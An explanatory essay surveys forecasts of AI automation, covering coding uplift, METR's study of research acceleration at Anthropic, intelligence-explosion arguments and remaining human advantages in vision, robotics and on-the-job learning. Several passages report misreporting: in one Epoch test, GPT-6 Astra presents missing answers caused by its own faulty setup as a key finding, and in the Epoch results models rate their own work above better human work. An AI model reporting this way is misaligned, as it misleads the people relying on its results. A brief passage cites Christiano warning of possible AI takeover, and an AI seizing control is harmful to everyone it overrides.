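The AI Futures Project first forecast coding automation from METR's horizons. It forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast depended heavily on judgment. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon needed for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. These and other changes moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

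In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave most weight to a different quantity, coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they track the gain, uplift minus 1, and in their simplest model they assume it doubles at a steady rate.

Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 now and 20 at full coding automation, and assumed that the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

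A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4. If we start from that figure, the gain is already 3 and needs only log₂(19 ÷ 3) = 2.66 doublings to reach 19. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, derived from Anthropic's surveys, that would take about nine months. The table also shows other starting points and targets discussed in the paper, and its last row uses a doubling time twice as long as Kokotajlo's.

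| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every | Uplift at full coding automation | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | March 2030 |

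The inputs move the date by about three years, even though every row assumes the same smooth growth. The authors' full model also allows for changes in computing power, in the size of the human workforce and in how much AI speeds up research. Each author then adjusted its output by judgment:

| Author | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
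| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland put his dates later than the model's because the model might contain mistakes and good training data might run short. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. All three forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, with no government slowing them down.

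These forecasts also cover only coding, which is just part of intellectual work. The authors give separate dates for AI that at least equals the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and those dates depend on how quickly AI research would progress once AI wrote all the code.

### Whether any time horizon equals full automation

A forecast based on time horizons needs a target, but it is unclear what that should be. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over jobs with eight-hour days. Its timings come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, while most employees know their projects well. When Kwa and colleagues tried real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

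Lifland and colleagues call it a huge weakness of their earlier method that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to be an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People with long experience of a project might always have an advantage that a test of separate tasks would not measure.

Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, 9.3 doublings take 25 months, instead of 37 at a constant pace. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months, because infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. A small assumption about the shape of the curve can therefore affect the forecast date more than METR's measurements do.

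Uplift has a clearer target, and the exact choice affects the date less. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, while raising a target time horizon from one month to three years adds about 21 months at the recent pace. But steady growth up to 20 is also a strong assumption. If AI did 90% of the coding instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual pace, the whole job would go only ten times faster. To reach 20, the human part has to shrink to 5%, and those last tasks are probably the hardest for AI. The paper responds that it would be unrealistic to assume people will always be better at some important part of coding. That supports the view that the human part will disappear, but it doesn't show that this will happen soon enough to keep uplift growing steadily.

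### Whether staff overestimate their own speedup

The uplift figures come largely from asking engineers how much faster AI makes them, and people judge this badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A later METR study, which Lifland and colleagues cite, found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these were too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it.

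Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argue that the growth rate could still be right. In the surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain over working without AI grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If staff always reported twice their true gain, the true gain would also have grown twelvefold, and correcting the error would delay the forecast by only one doubling time. The growth rate would be too high only if the exaggeration had grown. It may well have, because engineers who use AI for nearly everything have little recent experience of working without it.

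The raw survey figures imply a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-run trend. Kokotajlo then made a judgment call and settled on five months for the central case, partly in deference to the impressions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids self-reports. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that a newer model helps more, at least on one task, but nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't measure the total uplift needed for the forecast.

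### Three methods, similar dates

Lifland and colleagues respond to doubts about any one input mainly by noting that different inputs give similar dates. Besides uplift and time horizon, they extrapolated the leading AI company's yearly revenue and guessed how much it would earn once it had an Automated Coder. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He says he guessed the inputs without first working out the results, and he takes the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

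Agreement between the three methods is some reason to trust their dates, but not a strong one. Lifland chose the inputs for all three after years of publishing forecasts. The authors say they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own inputs. The methods also share assumptions about how fast computing power and algorithms will improve. If that progress slows, all three dates will be too early.

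### Whether success at coding carries over

Code suits AI training because a computer can check whether it works. METR's update in November included tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but it expects the horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The measure hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding in which the time people needed for a task barely predicted whether AI would succeed at it.

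The sharpest challenge comes from data on AI use inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that the chart implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make those figures about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from other test scores; METR did not measure it. He also discusses the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some real requests may be impossible for anyone.

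A gap of 133 times is about seven doublings, or 28 months at the recent pace. If AI improves as fast on ordinary work as on METR's tasks, it will reach any given horizon on ordinary work that much later, which would postpone the forecasts without overturning them. Kwa and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that suggests similar rates of improvement. AI did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, but improved on them about as fast. Naam disputes that this holds for real work, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the difference in growth rates persists, the delay will keep getting longer.

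## Could AI that does AI research bring the date much closer?

Forecasts based on time horizons mostly extend a pace that human researchers set. If AI took over the research, each better model would help build the next, and progress could speed up. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

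In modern versions of the argument, the machine only has to be good at AI research, which is mostly done on a computer, and not at physical work such as plumbing. But researchers no longer say, as Good did, that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Each improvement uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones, so progress could slow even if the number of AI systems doing research grows quickly.

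### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

One number, *r*, summarizes how the supply of research effort compares with the difficulty of making further progress. It is the number of times software efficiency (how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do) doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. Each time efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes √2, or about 1.4, times as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers finish it in about 0.7 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers need twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

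If the first doubling takes a year, the next four go like this:

| *r* | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 48 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2, 24 | 87 months |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

If *r* stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. A chip can only do so much useful work, so real software would reach a limit first, and *r* must eventually fall below 1. An intelligence explosion would go further the longer *r* stayed above 1.

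Nobody knows whether it is now above or below 1. The post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability is on values above 1, but the ranges are wide and extend below it. The data are also poor, because researchers have only imperfect measures of software effort and the resulting progress.

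Ramez Naam, who doubts that METR's time horizons describe real work, is more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Naam (2026) calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He also argued that nobody could see runaway acceleration in the data, but evidence from inside Anthropic six weeks later made that argument harder to defend.

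Whether *r* is above or below 1 also matters less in the short run than the word "explosion" suggests. In the table, five doublings take four years when *r* is 1.2 and a little over seven when it is 0.8. The moment of automation matters too, because a company that replaced a few thousand researchers with a far larger AI workforce would start the doublings at a much faster pace. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, makes this point, and in *Updates from METR report* (2026) he expects automated research to make progress much faster even if the pace never increases afterwards.

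### Whether experiments hold the loop back

The calculation above is based on labour alone, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software does not make more chips. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can largely replace the other and below 1 when each is of little use without the other.

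Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight, and AI multiplies research labour by 100 while computing power stays fixed. Research output rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, and tenfold if it is 1. If it is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour could take it past double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are substitutes. In a second model, which allows for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems, they are complements, meaning that a shortage of one holds back the other. If researchers can test ideas on small systems, labour can replace a lot of hardware. If an idea has to work at full size before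 anyone can trust it, experiments need more computing power as systems grow. Data from four companies over ten years are not enough to settle which model is right.

People can also be a bottleneck as long as some research tasks need them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two effects of better AI: it does more research per unit of computing power, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The second effect is essential in a model where every task is needed because, as with coding, the tasks left to people limit the speed of the whole job. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes both, and adds that companies might run short of data.

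### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Their time added up to that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use.

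Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The 95% interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 is too high, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks and said 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

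Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, a reader could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. This matters for forecasting because a steeper slope gives reason to expect faster progress to continue, while a single jump gives no reason to expect another. Calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that a point near the top of the index is worth the same as a point lower down, so the objection that capability scales have no equal units applies here too.

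METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, though it thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. Readers cannot check this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors.

| Finding | What it rests on |
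|---|---|
| Scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before | Measurement, on Anthropic's own index |
| Faster growth in training computation is not the cause | Internal data; METR is confident |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration | A guess; Anthropic redacted METR's reasons |
| No major bottleneck visible in the next 12 months | A tentative judgment; Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks |
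| Estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts for a future model | METR saw them, but Anthropic redacted them |

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. People were still in charge of the work that had sped up, so the study does not describe an AI improving itself alone.

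Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research and AI is the plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

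### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup for the people doing the research. A model's capability depends on both its training computation and its algorithms. If growth in training computation has not sped up, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Progress in algorithms depends in turn on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labour must rise by the square of the improvement, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, so keeping up the pace takes more help each month. Taking this into account, she roughly estimates that researchers would need to be sped up 10 times.

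In October, Anthropic's staff reported a figure of about 12 times. It comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, which people answered with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first accepted METR's conclusions but later changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he tests the reported speedups by asking what researchers would give up to keep their AI. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (experiment computing power)^0.45. If AI makes researchers seven times faster, it multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Taking away 91% of their computing power would cut progress by the same factor. Researchers who are seven times faster with AI should therefore prefer losing 90% of their computing power to losing the AI, and Tadepalli doubts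 that many would.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the latest AI. By the same formula, that implies a speedup of only 1.3 times. However, the researchers were comparing the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI, so their answer leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. It also comes from a different company. Even so, 1.3 and 12 are too far apart for forecasters to rely much on either.

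Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computation but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast and labour explains all of it, Greenblatt's formula requires a labour speedup of 5.3 times. If Anthropic has also doubled its computing power for experiments relative to trend, 3 times is enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that allowing for this growth brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

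Anthropic may have bought the extra chips because AI made its researchers more productive, in which case AI would still be the underlying cause. But a loop that needs more chips at every turn can't run faster than the company can get them, a limit that Good's loop didn't have.

Davidson splits the loop into stages, and the new evidence is strongest on how gains in capability add to research labour. He now thinks a given gain produces far more labour than he had believed. He has changed his view only slightly on whether extra labour leads to proportionally more research. METR's result counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, in which labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. It does not test the milder view, which he finds more plausible, that scarce computing power would cap the speedup at several times today's pace. He has also slightly raised his estimate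 of how much progress a given amount of research yields. He says that whether an intelligence explosion happens "could still go either way".

### Why the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts into 2027

Five days after METR's study, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. All of the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

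They first combined METR's two numbers. If the overall pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8 is 1.74). In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They then estimated the date in several ways.

| What the forecasters extended | Superhuman AI Researcher |
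|---|---|
| Recent gains in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| The speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| The growing speedup from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Their August model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |

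The February date is the least reliable. The forecasters got it by keeping only the small minority of their model's runs that matched the present, and a model with so few matching runs probably has something wrong with it. They looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match an estimate for May, the date moved later. The extrapolation of AI's research judgment uses a simplified version of the same model, so it is not an independent check. The other three methods rely on Anthropic's figures or on what staff say about their own speedup, so the agreement among the dates is weaker support than it looks. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

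Other people who follow the field moved in the same direction, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Dwarkesh Patel wrote on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. By contrast, the researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation was still 2040 in a debate that Patel published two weeks later.

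Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gave the most alarming forecast. He said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. In an interview with Patel, according to Mowshowitz, he said a takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause. His forecast doesn't give a date for AI outperforming people at most tasks, because an AI could seize control while still worse than people at many jobs, or outperform them at everything without ever trying to seize control.

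Tadepalli also argues that if in-house AI now determined which company progressed fastest, a company with weaker models should fall further behind. Google DeepMind seemed to have weaker models six months earlier, yet its newest Gemini models have largely closed the gap in public releases. Tadepalli grants that the company may still be behind on unreleased models. This recovery suggests that other things still matter a great deal, though it doesn't show that AI help is small.

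### From automated research to outperforming people

A superhuman AI researcher would still need to improve before it beat people at most intellectual work. Lifland and colleagues treat that as a separate milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so they expect the step from superhuman AI researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI to be quick. Tadepalli points out that people with later timelines usually dispute that step, and that METR's study provides no evidence about it.

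Before AI could outperform humans at most intellectual tasks, automated AI researchers would have to find ways to train AI for work unlike their own. They can learn within hours whether a change makes a training program run faster. But a lawyer may wait years to learn whether a contract was well drafted, and a manager may never find out whether a rejected candidate would have been better. AI companies have little data on such judgments, and extra research labour does not make the outcomes known any sooner.

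The gap might be short because a superhuman AI researcher would also work on the shortage of data. People learn a profession from a few years' experience, which is a tiny amount of data compared with what AI is trained on, so more efficient ways of learning must be possible. If AI systems found one, the shortage would matter much less. Nobody has yet shown that they would find it quickly.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is an even higher standard, because its physical tasks require capable robots and its cost condition depends partly on the supply of chips and power. Any system that met it would also dominate the top experts at cognitive work. These forecasters therefore couldn't consistently give HLMI more than a 35–65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and that range already assumes that no government or company slows progress.

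## What can people still do better than AI, and how long might that last?

AI already leads people in mathematics and in much of coding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%, according to 量子位 (QbitAI), a Chinese technology outlet. Also in September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. In coding, Google's Gemini reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the main university programming contest in September 2025. By May 2026, the best AI model on METR's software tasks could complete tasks that take people about three hours with an 80% success rate.

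*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions the two mathematical results, then describes much easier questions that leading models still get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Researchers call this uneven ability "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that Anthropic's newest model is "almost" AGI, where AGI means being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

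### Office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders check each result against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A task is ready to automate only when the result meets all of them.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI capability. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor, though, when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better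 human work, so asking a model to check itself would not reliably catch these faults.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives examples from an October round with slightly older models. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to copy but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

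A model can meet 82% of requirements on average and still pass no tasks, because a single fault is enough to fail a task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 about 2% of the time. At 97% per requirement, it would meet them all 54% of the time, so a gain of 15 points could take a model from failing nearly every task to passing about half. That gain may be hard to achieve, though, because Hong and colleagues suspect that models are meeting the easier requirements first.

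AI has already passed the threshold on one task, basic chart-making. Epoch removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a forerunner of the test, the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own work. AI failed every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

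AI also still does worse than paid professionals on most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The index uses real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in 2025. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, although better supporting software may explain part of the rise. Scale AI, which helped build the index, found that 35.7% of the early failed submissions included incomplete or malformed files, such as truncated videos or empty folders.

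### Easy questions, answered correctly every time

Kelly and her colleagues at Google tested how often AI fails at easy problems, whereas most benchmarks measure how hard a problem it can solve. They wrote 136 questions that people can answer without special knowledge, then made three close variants of each by changing names, order or layout, for a total of 544. They kept a question only if at least one model in a test group had got it wrong at least once, so the exam contains known weak spots and is not a sample of everyday requests.

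The researchers then gave every question six times to each of 18 models. They used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer a question and its three variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their estimated chance of getting all 16 right averaged only 86%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 | Right on all 16, vision questions only |
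|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning time did little to reduce these errors. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of one Gemini model from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. AI models also show consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

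Fable 5.2's vision score suggests that simple errors are still common when a model has to rely on vision. Mollick writes that the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors, which may be right for the office work he has in mind.

It is less clear whether people are more reliable than the best models. Human raters, working without calculators or other tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, a lower score than the best models'. If mistakes were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because people's mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions, but Kelly and colleagues didn't measure it.

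They did find that people and models struggle with different things. In a larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, while the models did the reverse.

### Eyes and hands

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this reversal in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer match an adult on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Evolution has refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people use these skills without noticing. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and it feels difficult because evolution has had little time to make people good at it.

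Engineers can't easily write rules for a skill that nobody can describe. Machine learning avoids that problem by learning from examples, but examples of physical skill are scarce. The internet has a vast amount of written reasoning and code, but hardly any record of how firmly to grip a wet plate.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests how well general language models can do physical tasks. The benchmarking firm had them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new rooms with different lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of these 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

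GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Walking is also an ancient skill, so Moravec's paradox fits it less well than the laundry, and a skill's age is only a rough guide to which tasks machines will fail.

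How a model connects to the robot also affects the score. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

Results on physical robots are lower but rising fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had managed on this test before. Earlier AIs had failed at the T-shirt task 143 times.

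### Learning on the job

New employees often perform badly at first and improve over months as they learn from mistakes and pick up how their workplace operates. AI researchers call this continual learning. In 2025, AI's weakness at it was a leading argument that AGI was further off than AI companies suggested.

People still learn on the job more easily than AI does, Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at their first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never played. Nobody would learn that way, however good the instructions. Patel argued that people are valuable at work less for their intelligence than for their ability to build up context and correct their own mistakes. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as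 easily as a person by 2032.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He also cited the lack of continual learning, since you couldn't tell a model something and expect it to remember. He added that models were poor at using computers.

AI has since become much better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The evidence on continual learning is less encouraging. A common substitute is to have a model write notes and reread them later, as in the humanoid test, but the notes in that test cover a few practice attempts, not months of work. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of whether AI can learn from experience while playing a complex board game. The first results suggested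 that it struggles to do so.

AI can also improve when its developers release a new model. Leading models at first had trouble beating Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but six months later the newest ones won more than 90% of their games at its basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If companies release better models every few months, users may get much of the improvement they would expect from an employee's first year. But a new release doesn't teach a model about a particular client or why a team abandoned its last plan. This kind of knowledge can matter a lot, as METR found when outside contractors worked far more slowly on its software than the people who maintained it.

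Patel has since moved his predictions much earlier, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. That progress is strong evidence of general ability, but it doesn't address his original argument, because proving a theorem takes little knowledge of a particular workplace.

### Whether today's gaps imply a long wait

A list of things AI can't do supports the conclusion that AGI is decades away only if there is also evidence that at least one of those gaps will close slowly. Several gaps that looked hard to close have closed quickly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges for the robots said he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. He had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but robots learned to do both tasks using cameras and more human demonstrations.

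Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an even sharper example. The company, which evaluates robot software, measured no progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. In the next three months, the odds for the best system rose 21-fold. A forecast made in August that assumed the flat trend would continue would have been badly wrong by November.

Reliability is the human advantage most likely to last. Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that the consistency of AI agents has improved more slowly than their average accuracy. Karpathy based much of his caution on self-driving cars. He had a faultless ride in one around 2014, but more than ten years later driverless taxis still served only some cities. He called the work between a good demonstration and a dependable product a "march of nines", in which going from 90% success to 99% takes about as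 much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%.

The odds of success on XDOF's tasks (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose 2.9-fold in two months. The table extends that pace and a much slower one of 2.4-fold a year, which is how fast Playground's robot index rose in the year to August 2026. That index compares systems with each other and doesn't measure success on XDOF's tasks, so the second column is only an illustration.

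| Average success on the 16 tasks | Wait if the odds rise 2.9-fold every two months | Wait if the odds rise 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 months | 2.9 years |
| 99% | 9 months | 5.7 years |
| 99.9% | 14 months | 8.3 years |

Two test results are weak evidence of a trend, and the recent pace may not last. The same robot could become dependable in early 2028 or not until 2035, and its current failures are consistent with either date.

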